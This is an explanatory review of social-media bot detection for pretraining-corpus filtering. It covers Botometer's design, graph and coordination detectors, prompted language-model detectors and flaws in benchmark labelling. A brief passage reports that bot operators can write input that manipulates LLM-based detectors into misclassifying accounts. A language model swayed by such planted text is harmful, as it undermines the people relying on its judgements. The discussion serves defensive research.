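A web crawl stores pages rather than accounts. If forty people write in a forum thread, the crawler saves the thread as one document, and the filters in a typical pipeline keep or drop it as a whole. To remove one bot's comments, a builder would have to split the page into comments and match each to its username before text extraction discards the names. This would take different rules for many page layouts. Even then, the account's profile, contacts and posting history are on other pages, which the crawler may have missed or saved years later.

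Archives of Reddit and GitHub comments let a corpus builder collect everything that one account posted and when. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* did this for Reddit users with at least 200 comments, recording the time of each comment. The StarCoder and BlenderBot developers had similar archives but do not describe using posting histories to identify bots.

Developers may then remove the usernames to protect privacy. In both StarCoder data sets, they replaced each name with a number that identifies a participant only within one conversation. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of Reddit posts for social research, keeps identifiers that link a user's posts to each other, but its terms prohibit linking them back to a recognisable Reddit account. These protections are sensible, but they mean that a developer with a better bot detector has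 to return to the original archive, if it still exists, and start again instead of applying the detector to the finished data.

No general-purpose pretraining corpus from 2025 or 2026 appears to document a filter that removes bots by author. The pipelines of Olmo 3 and CuraWeb are described in detail and include none. Companies such as X and Meta have account data for posts on their own platforms and could filter their training text by account without disclosing it. The closest recent example is a much smaller project, *IDIOLEX* (2026), which trains a model of individual writing styles and dialects on Reddit comments. *IDIOLEX* discards comments from AutoModerator and from deleted or removed users because none of these names belongs to one consistent person.

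## How do bot detectors decide that an account is automated?

Username lists catch only bots with telltale names. To find a bot with an ordinary name, a detector has to infer automation from what the account does and which accounts it interacts with. Most detectors learn to do this from accounts already labelled as bots or humans. The best-known is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University launched in 2014 to check Twitter accounts. The university's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) now runs it.

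### Botometer, step by step

The developers first need examples of bots and humans. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) lists 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans from eight collections for version 3 of the detector. Researchers labelled some of these accounts by hand and caught others in traps. One team ran accounts that posted meaningless messages, expecting that only bots would follow them. The developers also bought about 1,000 fake followers from a vendor.

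Next, the software computes 1,209 numbers, called features, for each account. They describe its profile, contacts, reposts and mentions, and the wording, emotional tone and timing of its posts. Some features measure mismatches. For example, an account that seems to have averaged one post a day for five years but has posted 500 times a day since Monday may be deleting old posts to hide how much it posts.

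A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then classifies the account. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the account follows ten times as many people as follow it. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the labelled accounts, so the trees often give different results. The raw bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot.

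If 30 trees out of 100 vote "bot", the score is 0.3, which many users took to mean a 30% chance that the account was a bot. To make that reading more accurate, version 3 passes the raw score through a fitted curve, so that about 80% of the training accounts with a calibrated score of 0.8 are bots. Calibration does not change the ranking of the accounts.

The calibrated score still reflects the training data, in which roughly half the accounts are bots. Botometer therefore also reports a "complete automation probability", which uses Bayes' theorem and an assumed base rate of 15%:

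P(bot | S) = 0.15 × P(S | bot) ÷ (0.15 × P(S | bot) + 0.85 × P(S | human))

Here S is the account's raw score, and P(S | bot) and P(S | human) measure how common that score is among labelled bots and labelled humans. Suppose 12% of bots and 2% of humans have scores very close to S. With a base rate of 15%, the formula gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.017), or about a 51% chance that the account is a bot. So even when a score is six times as common among bots as among humans, the account may be about equally likely to be either. The same score would give 86% with a base rate of 50%, and only 11% with a base rate of 2%.

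The 15% comes from a 2017 estimate that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Botometer's developers made that estimate with the tool's second version, so it isn't independent evidence, and there is no reason to expect the same rate on Reddit or GitHub.

In the last step, the user chooses a threshold score above which an account is labelled a bot. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) lowered it from the usual 0.5 to 0.3 and labelled 21.1% of its accounts as bots. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) uses two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.65, so that it can label some accounts "unknown", and calls an account a bot only if a separately trained model agrees. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, warn against arbitrary thresholds because many accounts mix automatic and manual posting, and prefer to compare the spread of scores between groups. That comparison can show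 whether one group is more automated than another, but a corpus builder has to decide about each account.

### Why later versions combine specialised classifiers

On its own training collections, version 3 gave a random bot a higher score than a random human 97% of the time. Unfamiliar bots were much harder to detect. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) trained random forests on one collection of accounts and tested them on another. Humans mostly got low scores whichever collection they came from, but so did many of the unfamiliar bots.

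The bots varied more than the humans did. Adjective use helped identify spambots that advertised products, while sentiment was more useful for identifying bots that attacked or supported politicians. Fake followers stood out because they followed far more accounts than followed them. A single random forest trained on all these kinds of bots learns mainly from the kind with the most examples.

Version 4 keeps the general forest and adds one for each kind of bot, trained on bots of that kind and an equal number of human accounts. The account's score comes from the most confident classifier. Suppose the general forest gives an account a bot score of 0.3, which counts as 0.7 in favour of "human". A score of 0.9 from the fake-follower forest would outweigh that and give the account a high bot score. If no specialised forest scored it above 0.6, the account would pass as human.

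Across six test collections, average recall rose from 42% to 84% and average precision from 52% to 64%, though two of the collections shared some bots with the training data. On a combined test set, recall rose only from 77% to 86% and precision stayed at 70%. Because precision didn't improve, version 4 caught more bots but also wrongly flagged more humans, about 37 for every 100 bots in that test set, up from 33.

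A new kind of bot can still escape detection until somebody labels examples of it. The tool also depends on what the platform supplies. It lost 49 features when Twitter stopped providing certain time zone and language data.

Botometer version 4 needs an account's 200 latest posts and its recent mentions, and Twitter's limits allowed a user to check at most 43,200 accounts a day. For larger jobs, the developers made BotometerLite, which uses only profile data. It could check 8.6 million accounts a day but is somewhat less accurate. Twitter attached a copy of the author's profile to every post it supplied, so BotometerLite can also score accounts in an old archive as they were when they posted.

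### Judging an account by its contacts

A graph neural network treats accounts as points and their follows, replies or reposts as lines between them. Each account starts with a list of numbers describing its profile and posts. The network repeatedly combines each account's list with those of its neighbours. After two rounds, the list also includes information about the neighbours' neighbours. A classifier then uses the combined list to label the account as a bot or a human. This can expose a bot with a convincing profile if most of its contacts are bots.

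The method is weaker against bots that befriend real people. Cresci describes recent bots that have many genuine friends and followers, use stolen names and photographs, and post a few malicious messages among many neutral ones. Some newer networks are designed to detect this camouflage and give suspicious links less weight. The method may also harm people whom bots follow, since nobody fully controls who follows them.

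*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several graph detectors on Fox8-23, a set of 1,140 Twitter bots that posted text from language models and 1,140 human accounts. The best detector, CACL, classified 98.0% of the accounts correctly. The accuracy of three versions of another detector, BotRGCN, ranged from 67.5% to 97.4% depending on the kinds of data they used, so using a graph doesn't by itself guarantee high accuracy.

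### Groups that act alike

By about 2012, some researchers had begun to look for groups of accounts under common control instead of judging accounts one at a time, because individual bots had become too convincing. In an experiment that Cresci cites, technically skilled social media users recognised older bots 91% of the time but newer ones only 24%.

One method encodes each account's history as a string of letters, one letter per type of post, and looks for long stretches that several accounts share. Another compares the times at which accounts post. One person might post at 9:02, 9:17 and 11:40 on a given day, but forty people are unlikely to share all three times. These methods need no labelled examples, but they may have to compare every pair of accounts, which is about 500 billion pairs for a million accounts.

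Small, loosely coordinated groups of bots can escape detection because they leave too little evidence. Cresci also warns that detectors can mistake people who coordinate closely for bots. This could happen to activists who all post a prepared message at an agreed hour.

Detectors that work without labelled examples can do poorly on benchmarks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, UnDBot, which looks for communities in the network of accounts, classified only 52% of the accounts in Fox8-23 correctly. It flagged 99.8% of the bots, but also about 96% of the humans. The test may be unfair, because a benchmark assembled from separate collections can break up the communities UnDBot looks for.

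Still, group detection best fits the main reason for filtering by author, because it could expose one office posing as a thousand people, even if paid trolls typed every post.

### Asking a language model

The simplest newer approach is to give a language model an account's profile and posts and ask whether the account is a bot. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) puts the instructions both before and after the posts to keep the model on task in a long prompt. The model returns a verdict with an explanation. It needs no training on labelled accounts and can detect signs that are hard to express as a feature, such as a supposed nurse who never mentions work.

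*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) reports 67% accuracy for its prompted detector on TwiBot-20, a widely used set of labelled Twitter accounts. The detector did worse than BotBuster, a trained detector, on all three of the paper's benchmarks. When one of the models tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had no examples to follow, 83% of the accounts it flagged were bots, but it found only 23% of the bots. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and current models may do considerably better.

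The bot's operator writes much of the model's input, so the operator can also try to make the model misclassify the account. Orenstein and Birman report that such attacks can reduce accuracy by up to 48%.

Language models can also be one part of a larger detector. The survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports that combining them with images, timing and contacts has raised F1 by up to 9 percentage points on TwiBot-22, a dataset of a million accounts, 14% of which are bots.

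### Detectors for accounts run by language models

Bots that write with a language model no longer have to repeat themselves, so detectors lose one of the clearest signs of automation. TRACE-Bot, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, therefore combines several weaker signs. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to turn the text in an account's profile into a list of numbers. It also runs every post through two AI-text detectors and records the average, the extremes and the variation of their scores.

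TRACE-Bot also writes the account's history as a string, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and then compresses the string. A regular pattern such as ORPORPORP shrinks more than an irregular one. A small neural network then combines all this with profile data such as follower counts and the account's creation date.

TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46% of the accounts in Fox8-23 and 97.50% of those in BotSim-24, whose bots come from a simulation. But its new parts, the AI-text scores and the posting history, added little. When Wang and colleagues removed them and kept only the profile data, accuracy stayed at 98.46% on Fox8-23 and rose to 99.00% on BotSim-24. The AI-text scores alone gave 82% accuracy on Fox8-23 and 80% on BotSim-24.

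On these two benchmarks, the detector could recognise an AI-run account without looking at its posts. That seems too easy, perhaps because the humans in Fox8-23 came from four older collections. Their profiles may differ from the bots' simply because different researchers gathered them at different times.

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) also uses account records. Its detector was trained on 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had labelled by looking at their profiles, so its scores may partly reflect what made those reviewers suspicious. The only test on outside data was an inspection of the highest-scoring accounts in a sample of 100.

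### After Twitter restricted its data

Botometer used to fetch an account's data from Twitter whenever somebody asked for a score. Kai-Cheng Yang, who led Botometer's development, warned in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Twitter API changes set to disrupt public interest research* that even a very low charge for data would force the team to close the tool or charge for it. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter began charging $42,000 a month for large-scale access in spring 2023.

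Since June 2024 the tool has existed as Botometer X, an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. According to the software notes for OSoMe's *botometer*, these scores come from BotometerLite, so they rely on profile data alone, without the thousand or so other features or the specialised classifiers. The archive has no scores for accounts created since June 2023, and an account that changed hands in 2024 keeps its old score. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* page lists two related tools, BotAmp and BotSlayer, as unavailable.

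Users can still calculate new scores for X accounts, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* catalogue entry, but they have to supply the account data themselves. TRACE-Bot's code is public and has the same requirement. A builder who already has an old Twitter archive can therefore run a detector on it, but must first get the data from X to check recent posts.

Botometer works only on Twitter accounts, and a detector trained on Twitter can't simply be used on another site, where profiles and habits differ. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) considered existing methods unlikely to transfer to TikTok and only counted accounts that posted more than 100 times in an hour. For Reddit, the existing archives are enough to search for repeated comments or shared posting times. Newer public posts can be collected with Communalytic, a tool described in Social Media Lab's *Bluesky data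 is now available via Communalytic* (2024).

Bluesky is the most open of the three. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes getting a list of known accounts from Bluesky's servers and sampling just over a million of them, with 66 million posts. OSoMe's *Open Source* page offers a program that collects Bluesky's public stream of posts. *Real time detection of coordinated bots on Bluesky*, on Fabio Giglietto's website, summarises a method for finding groups of bots there while they are active. A corpus builder could therefore collect the account data along with the text.

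The table compares the data each family of detectors needs with the data a corpus builder would have from a web crawl or from an archive that records who wrote each comment.

| Family | Data it needs | In a web crawl? | In an archive with usernames? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many features (Botometer version 4) | Profile, 200 recent posts, mentions, contacts | No | Partly: posts and times, but rarely full profiles or contacts |
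| Profile only (BotometerLite) | Profile at the time of posting | No | Yes in old Twitter archives; often missing elsewhere |
| Graph neural networks | Descriptions of many accounts and the links between them | No | Partly: replies, but rarely lists of followers |
| Groups that act alike | Posts and times for many accounts | Rarely | Yes |
| Prompted language model | Profile and a run of posts | Rarely | Posts yes, profile often missing |
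| Detectors for AI-run accounts (TRACE-Bot) | Profile, posting history, wording | No | Partly: history and wording, but often not the profile data that did most of the work |

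## Do bot detection benchmarks measure the right thing?

Most published accuracy figures for bot detectors come from benchmarks, collections of accounts that researchers have labelled as bots or humans. A developer trains a detector on part of a benchmark and tests it on the rest. Because both parts come from the same collection, a detector may score well by recognising how those accounts were gathered rather than by recognising bots. TRACE-Bot's near-perfect results from profile data alone raised this suspicion. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated it for eleven public Twitter datasets in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They found 58 papers that each used at least one of these datasets.

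### How far a few yes-or-no tests can go

Hays and colleagues replaced the elaborate detectors with a single decision tree of at most four levels. To build a tree, software searches the features for a test, such as "more than 1,000 followers", that best separates the labelled bots from the labelled humans. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups. Each level adds at most one test per account, so a four-level tree applies no more than four. Such a small model can't encode much information about bots, and anyone can see why it classifies an account as it does.

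The table compares the accuracy of these trees with the best published result for each dataset. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

| Dataset | Levels in the tree | Tree | Best published detector | Always guessing the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
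| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| pan-2019 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | None found | 0.53 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The tree scored within five points of the published result on seven of the ten datasets that had one. Accuracy overstates the tree's performance on yang-2013, where humans outnumber bots ten to one. Its balanced accuracy there was only 0.79. The largest gap was on rtbust-2019, whose creators had identified bots by the suspicious timing of their reposts, and the tree had no access to timing data.

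One successful test for cresci-2017 was whether an account had ever used the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project that gathered information about natural disasters from Twitter. When somebody tweeted the word, an automated account replied with a question about their situation, and the researchers took a sensible answer as proof that the person was human. The bots in the dataset were spammers and fake followers from other sources, and few of them had reason to mention earthquakes. A different single test also reached 0.98.

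In caverlee-2011, classifiers could distinguish spam accounts from the others largely by the date an account was created. The dataset's creators used decoy accounts to attract spammers for about eight months, starting in December 2009. Spam accounts probably did not last long on Twitter before somebody reported them, so few of those caught were more than a month old when collection began.

For twibot-2020, the tree checked only whether Twitter had verified the account. The dataset's creators started from well-known accounts and followed their connections, which probably brought in many other verified accounts. They then labelled every verified account human without further review, so a detector that learns this rule reproduces their labelling decision.

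### Testing on a dataset the detector has not seen

Hays and colleagues tested whether rules learned from one dataset work on the others, as they should if bots really were this easy to recognise. They used random forests of 100 trees, which can learn more complicated patterns than a single small tree. The forests were given four counts for each account: followers, accounts followed, tweets and Twitter lists that included it. A forest trained on one dataset usually did no better than guessing on another. It sometimes did worse, which can happen if bots are the very active accounts in one dataset and humans are the very active accounts in the other.

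They then trained a forest on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. The table gives its balanced accuracy on accounts from the datasets it had trained on, then on the one left out. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy, F1 and numbers of accounts, and are rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Dataset left out | Familiar datasets | Dataset left out | Bots caught there | Humans flagged there |
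|---|---|---|---|---|
| twibot-2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 35% | 25% |
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 15% | 10% |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 20% | 15% |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 40% | 25% |
| stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 40% | 30% |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 50% | 40% |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 | Nearly all | 75% |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 75% | 25% |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 95% | 30% |
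| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 80% | 15% |

The random forest did well on only three datasets left out of its training: midterm-2018, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017. The two Cresci datasets share a set of purchased fake followers, so when one was left out, the training data still included some of its accounts. Hays and colleagues attribute the result for midterm-2018 to similar methods of collecting and labelling accounts.

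The last column matters most to a corpus builder. The same procedure flagged about 10% of the humans in one dataset and 75% in another, and its performance on familiar accounts would not have predicted the difference. Even on the three datasets where it did well, it flagged between 15% and 30% of the humans. A detector with more than four features might do better, although in the tests on pairs of datasets, using every feature the two shared gave much the same results.

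Botometer's developers had already tried to solve the problem by training a separate classifier for each kind of bot. But collections of the same kind of bot also differ. A single test identified which of two purchases a fake follower came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. For spam bots from seven collections, a four-level decision tree identified the right collection with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.14 for guessing. The human accounts also showed signs of which collection they came from. Adding another collection therefore helps a detector recognize accounts from that collection, but may not help it much with bots that nobody has collected.

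### The reply from the dataset creators

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023) answered on behalf of the field in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They had compiled the cresci-2017 dataset, and they pointed out an error about its origin, which Hays and colleagues later fixed.

Their main technical objection is that the small trees exploit leaked information, meaning clues a detector would not have when it meets unknown accounts. A word that happens to mark one group of humans is useless for finding bots elsewhere, so they consider it unfair to compare such a tree with a serious detector. Hays and colleagues agree that the trees would make poor detectors, but they say the software picked "earthquake" from all the words in the posts and that they learned only afterwards why it worked. A neural network trained on the same posts could learn the same shortcut, and nobody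 could tell from its score. Many detectors also use verification status and creation dates, which are ordinary profile data. The leak is therefore a fault in the benchmark, and the objection does not make the scores more trustworthy.

Cresci and colleagues also point out that the datasets date from 2011 to 2020 and that many of the accounts are older still. The data's age matters less for a corpus builder than for a platform, because web archives contain plenty of text from those years. But good scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a detector works on recent bots.

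Another defence is that bots normally belong to botnets, groups that one operator runs for one purpose. Members of a botnet resemble each other, so a collection of them will look narrow however carefully researchers gather it. This explains much of the difference between the spam collections. It doesn't explain the earthquake or verification shortcuts, which arose from how researchers chose or labelled the humans. Those shortcuts matter because an author filter's false positives depend on how well the detector has learned what humans look like.

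They also argue that a complete bot dataset is impossible. Operators hide their bots, so nobody knows how many botnets exist or what the undiscovered ones are like, and nobody can draw a random sample of bots. This is a good reason not to blame the dataset creators, but it also means that a corpus builder can't measure what share of all bots a filter catches. False positives are easier to measure, because measuring them takes only a fair sample of people.

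The most useful objection for a corpus builder is that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts. A method that looks for groups of accounts acting alike can work without labels, in which case it can't learn a shortcut from them. Such a method could make a filter for coordinated campaigns workable, but measuring how many real people it flags would still require reliable labels. Cresci and colleagues also cite studies whose suspected bots largely matched accounts that platforms later removed. These studies show that researchers can find some malicious accounts, but not how many real people a detector would flag across a whole site.

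Both sides agree that supervised detectors depend heavily on their training data and generalise poorly. Cresci and colleagues object that earlier papers, including their own, had already reported this, and add that no single detector can catch every kind of bot. Nothing in their reply supports running a ready-made supervised detector on a new corpus's authors.

### Who decides that an account is a bot?

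A benchmark score also depends on the labels being right. Some labelling methods produce labels that are almost certainly right, but only for a narrow group of accounts. Researchers who buy followers from a vendor can be confident that the accounts are fake, but they learn only about that vendor's stock. Some of the humans in cresci-2015 had followed a research account and solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software. People who volunteer for this may not be typical users.

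Other methods cover more accounts but measure something different. In yang-2013, accounts that posted links from public lists of malicious sites count as bots, and the rest count as human. A person's hijacked account could therefore count as a bot, and a bot that posted only political slogans would count as human. Labels based on platform suspensions have a similar problem. Cresci cites an experiment in which Twitter removed 60% of the older bots but only 5% of the newer ones, so treating the surviving accounts as human would mislabel nearly all the newer bots.

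Most datasets rely on people's judgement. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) did this unusually carefully for *TwiBot-20*, the dataset that Hays and colleagues call twibot-2020. They started from 40 accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport and collected 229,573 users by following their connections. For each account to be labelled, five paid crowdworkers made a judgement using a guide with five signs of a bot, such as repeated tweets, unoriginal content and heavy automation. The researchers kept only the judgements of workers who got more than 80% of a set of clear test cases right.

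An unverified account received a label when four of the five workers agreed. For the rest, the researchers sent the account a simple question by direct message and judged any reply. They examined the remaining accounts themselves and dropped any they could not agree on. This last step makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes some of the hardest cases from the test, which a real filter would still have to classify.

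Workers who follow the guide and look for repetitive posts and commercial links may also mislabel a person who posts that way as a bot. A detector that learns the same signs will then score well for repeating the mistake. To check the labels, Feng and colleagues compared them with patterns from earlier research. The labelled bots had fewer followers relative to the accounts they followed, as expected. But they also tweeted less than the humans, contrary to earlier work, and Feng and colleagues suggested that they did so to avoid detection. If the labels can be correct whether or not they match the earlier patterns, the comparison can't show that they are correct.

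People's opinions may also affect their judgements. Hays and colleagues cite two 2021 studies as evidence that people tend to think accounts they disagree with are bots. If most of a dataset's annotators share a political outlook, their labels could train a detector to mistake the other side's supporters for bots. A majority vote would not remove a bias that most of the annotators share. Nobody appears to have measured how much this has affected the standard benchmarks.

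More recently, La Gatta et al. analysed how well people recognised bots in a five-day experiment on DartPost, a social network built for research, with 225 American participants and 80 bots. The researchers ran the bots themselves, so they knew which accounts were bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to influence people while avoiding an automatic detector. Each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected. They received no feedback, and their performance did not measurably improve after the second day.

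Only 86 participants were active. The 49 native English speakers among them achieved an F1 score of 0.516 at spotting bots, and the 37 non-native speakers 0.153. La Gatta et al. suggest that familiarity with the American topics the bots discussed, such as Medicare, may explain the gap better than language. Either explanation would be a problem for TwiBot-20, which keeps tweets in their original languages and whose users most often gave India or the United States as their location. The scores measure how well participants judged accounts, not whether non-native writers are more likely to be mistaken for bots.

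The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were small and their scores are hard to reconcile. If the scores were simple averages, combining them over all 86 people would give the same figure however the researchers grouped the people. The scores for men and women combine to about 0.45, but those for native and non-native speakers combine to 0.36, and those for people with more and less education to 0.15. Either the scores are not simple averages or some of them are wrong.

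A more robust finding is that accounts reported by more people were more likely to be bots. About 26% of all the accounts were bots, compared with 47% of those with one report, 63% of those with two and 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts received four. This supports using several annotators, as TwiBot-20 did. But nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, and 38 of these were bots.

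### TwiBot-22 and newer datasets

Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) collected a million users for *TwiBot-22*, the much larger successor to TwiBot-20, by starting from the account of NeurIPS, an AI conference, and following connections outwards. At each step they chose accounts that differed in age, activity, followers or verification status. This makes the sample of Twitter users more varied, but it is still not random.

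Feng and colleagues had 17 researchers from their own group label 1,000 of the dataset's million accounts by hand. They used 800 of these to train seven classifiers, and wrote eight rules based on spam keywords and profile details such as verification. Software then combined the outputs of the classifiers and rules to label the whole dataset. These labels matched the researchers' judgements on 181 of the 200 accounts held back for testing, or 90.5%. If that rate held across the dataset, about 95,000 of the million labels would be wrong, while only 139,943 accounts are labelled as bots.

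Models produced TwiBot-22's labels, so a detector can score well by making the same mistakes as those models. Feng and colleagues tested 35 detectors and concluded that those using the network of contacts generally worked best. The top three on TwiBot-22 were BotRGCN, GAT and GCN, with accuracies of 79.7%, 79.5% and 78.4%. The seven classifiers behind the labels included graph networks of the same three types, so the detectors' lead may partly reflect agreement with those classifiers. However, graph-based detectors also did well on TwiBot-20, which people labelled.

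Even the best of these scores is modest. NameBot, which uses only usernames, had an accuracy of 70.6% and an F1 score of 0.005, so it almost certainly labeled nearly every account human. BotRGCN's accuracy was only nine points higher, with an F1 score of 0.575. TwiBot-22 therefore doesn't seem to have a shortcut as easy as the one in cresci-2017, at least for the detectors that Feng and colleagues tried, and noisy labels may be the bigger problem.

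A low benchmark score doesn't show why a detector did badly. In one comparison, Botometer's accuracy was 94.2% on cresci-2017, 53.1% on TwiBot-20 and 49.9% on TwiBot-22. The TwiBot-20 paper had reported a similar fall and concluded that bots had evolved. The fall could also come from different definitions of a bot, wrong labels, or shortcuts in the older dataset that did not exist in the newer ones.

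A detector with a better benchmark score can also transfer less well between communities within one dataset. Feng and colleagues took ten communities from TwiBot-22, trained detectors on one and tested them on another. GAT had beaten the older detector LOBO by 3.8 points on the ordinary TwiBot-22 test, but did 2.55 points worse than LOBO across communities.

Later datasets improve on some of these weaknesses but keep others. *MGTAB* (2023) used nine annotators for each of its roughly 10,000 accounts, nearly twice as many annotators as TwiBot-20 used. But it started from 100 accounts active in a debate about Japan's release of nuclear wastewater, and discarded users with little connection to that debate. A detector trained on MGTAB may therefore learn how people and bots behave in that one debate.

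*How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) introduces MISBOT, another dataset with mostly automatic labels. For this dataset, 315 people each labelled 1,000 accounts, along with 20 accounts whose status was already known. The 300 people whose work was kept correctly labelled 93.75% of the known accounts, but their agreement with each other was only 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The known accounts may have been easier to label than the rest. The automatic labeller trained on this work was 85% accurate on test accounts. In a separate check of 100 accounts, its agreement with an expert was 0.74 on a similar scale.

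Research on misinformation detection, a related problem, shows how detectors learn shortcuts. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) trained detectors on data in which an irrelevant trait, such as positive or negative sentiment, always went with the same label, then tested them on data in which the pairing was reversed. The detectors became better at recognising sentiment but did not learn to tell true from false. Real bot datasets rarely contain such a perfect pairing, though the verification badge in TwiBot-20 comes close for the accounts that have one.

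None of these papers repeats the small-tree test on TwiBot-22, MGTAB or MISBOT, so we don't know whether a few questions would work as well there. But the older datasets are still in use, and detectors trained on them still transfer poorly. In March 2026, La Gatta et al. tested two detectors, BotBuster and RFS, on the DartPost accounts, using versions trained on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 or caverlee-2011. The test set seems to have been about half bots. BotBuster's accuracy was 56%, 52% and 43% respectively. RFS scored 47%, 39% and 51%, but in the last case it labeled every account a bot.

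This test was hard because DartPost is not Twitter and the bots had practised against a detector of the same design as RFS, so BotBuster's results are the fairer guide. Both detectors improved when La Gatta et al. retrained them on labelled DartPost accounts, BotBuster to 61% and RFS to 72%. A corpus builder could likewise retrain a detector on a labelled sample of accounts from each site, but would have to rely on human judgement for the labels because, unlike the DartPost researchers, they would not know which accounts were bots.

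## How often are detectors wrong on accounts outside the benchmarks?

The simplest test of a detector in real use is to run it on accounts known to belong to people. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on several groups of such accounts on Twitter. They also ran it on accounts known to be automated, including those listed by Botwiki, an online collection of creative bots. They counted an account as a bot if Botometer scored it above 0.5, the usual threshold.

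| Accounts | Date | Correct answer | Share Botometer got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | April 2018 | Human | 47% |
| Members of the US Congress | May 2019 | Human | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | May 2019 | Human | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | Human | 12% |
| Female directors | May 2019 | Human | 14% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | Human | 17.7% |
| UN Women staff | May 2019 | Human | 21.9% |
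| Staff of the news agency dpa | May 2019 | Human | 35.9% |
| Bots known from *New Scientist* | May 2019 | Bot | 36% |
| Bots listed by Botwiki | May 2019 | Bot | 60.7% |

Botometer's error rate on members of Congress fell from 47% to almost nothing in 13 months. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that its developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. They couldn't confirm this, but error rates for the other groups were still high in May 2019, which suggests that the detector had learned to recognize members of Congress rather than people in general. In *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) report that the training data includes 5,918 celebrity accounts, all labelled human, but they don't name the celebrities.

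Cresci and colleagues, a group that includes two of Botometer's developers, reply that members of Congress and Nobel laureates are a poor test because teams of staff usually run such accounts with special software, so they don't resemble ordinary ones. This is a good reason not to apply the 47% to Twitter as a whole. The objection is less convincing for individual journalists, and a press officer's posts are still human writing. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found automation in only one of 27 politicians' accounts that Botometer had flagged. Its owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter as well. Most of the others had been inactive.

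### Inspecting the accounts that Botometer flagged

Lists of public figures can't show how a detector performs on ordinary users, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated an earlier study that had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of seven German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019 they downloaded the parties' followers again and scored the 521,991 accounts that had tweeted at least once. At the earlier study's unusually high threshold of 0.76, Botometer flagged 270,572 of them, or 51.8%.

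They sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109 to inspect. They looked at each account's posts, the timing of the posts, the apps used to send them and any conversations with other users, and found no social bots.

More than a fifth of the 109 accounts had tweeted only once. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet received close to the maximum bot score. One of the 109 belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017. Other people had stopped posting months or years earlier, shared a few Instagram links, or let a mobile game tweet their progress in return for a reward. Kazemi (2020) had already noted on Twitter that the tool flagged people who only ever pressed the share button on news sites.

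The reliability of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not on the share of the population it covers. Cresci and colleagues object that 109 accounts are only 0.04% of those flagged, but that alone doesn't make the sample unreliable. If the 109 were a random sample, finding no bots among them would make it unlikely that more than about 3% of the flagged accounts were bots. Three percent would still be more than 7,000 accounts, so Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess of zero is less certain than it sounds.

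Gallwitz and Kreil's strict definition of a bot also matters, because they were looking for automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. An account with one tweet offers little evidence either way, and a purchased fake follower could look much the same. Cresci and colleagues also criticize them for ignoring suspended accounts and for treating accounts that post through other apps as human, whereas many detectors count partly automated accounts as bots. For a corpus builder, though, an Instagram caption that an app copies to Twitter is still a person's writing.

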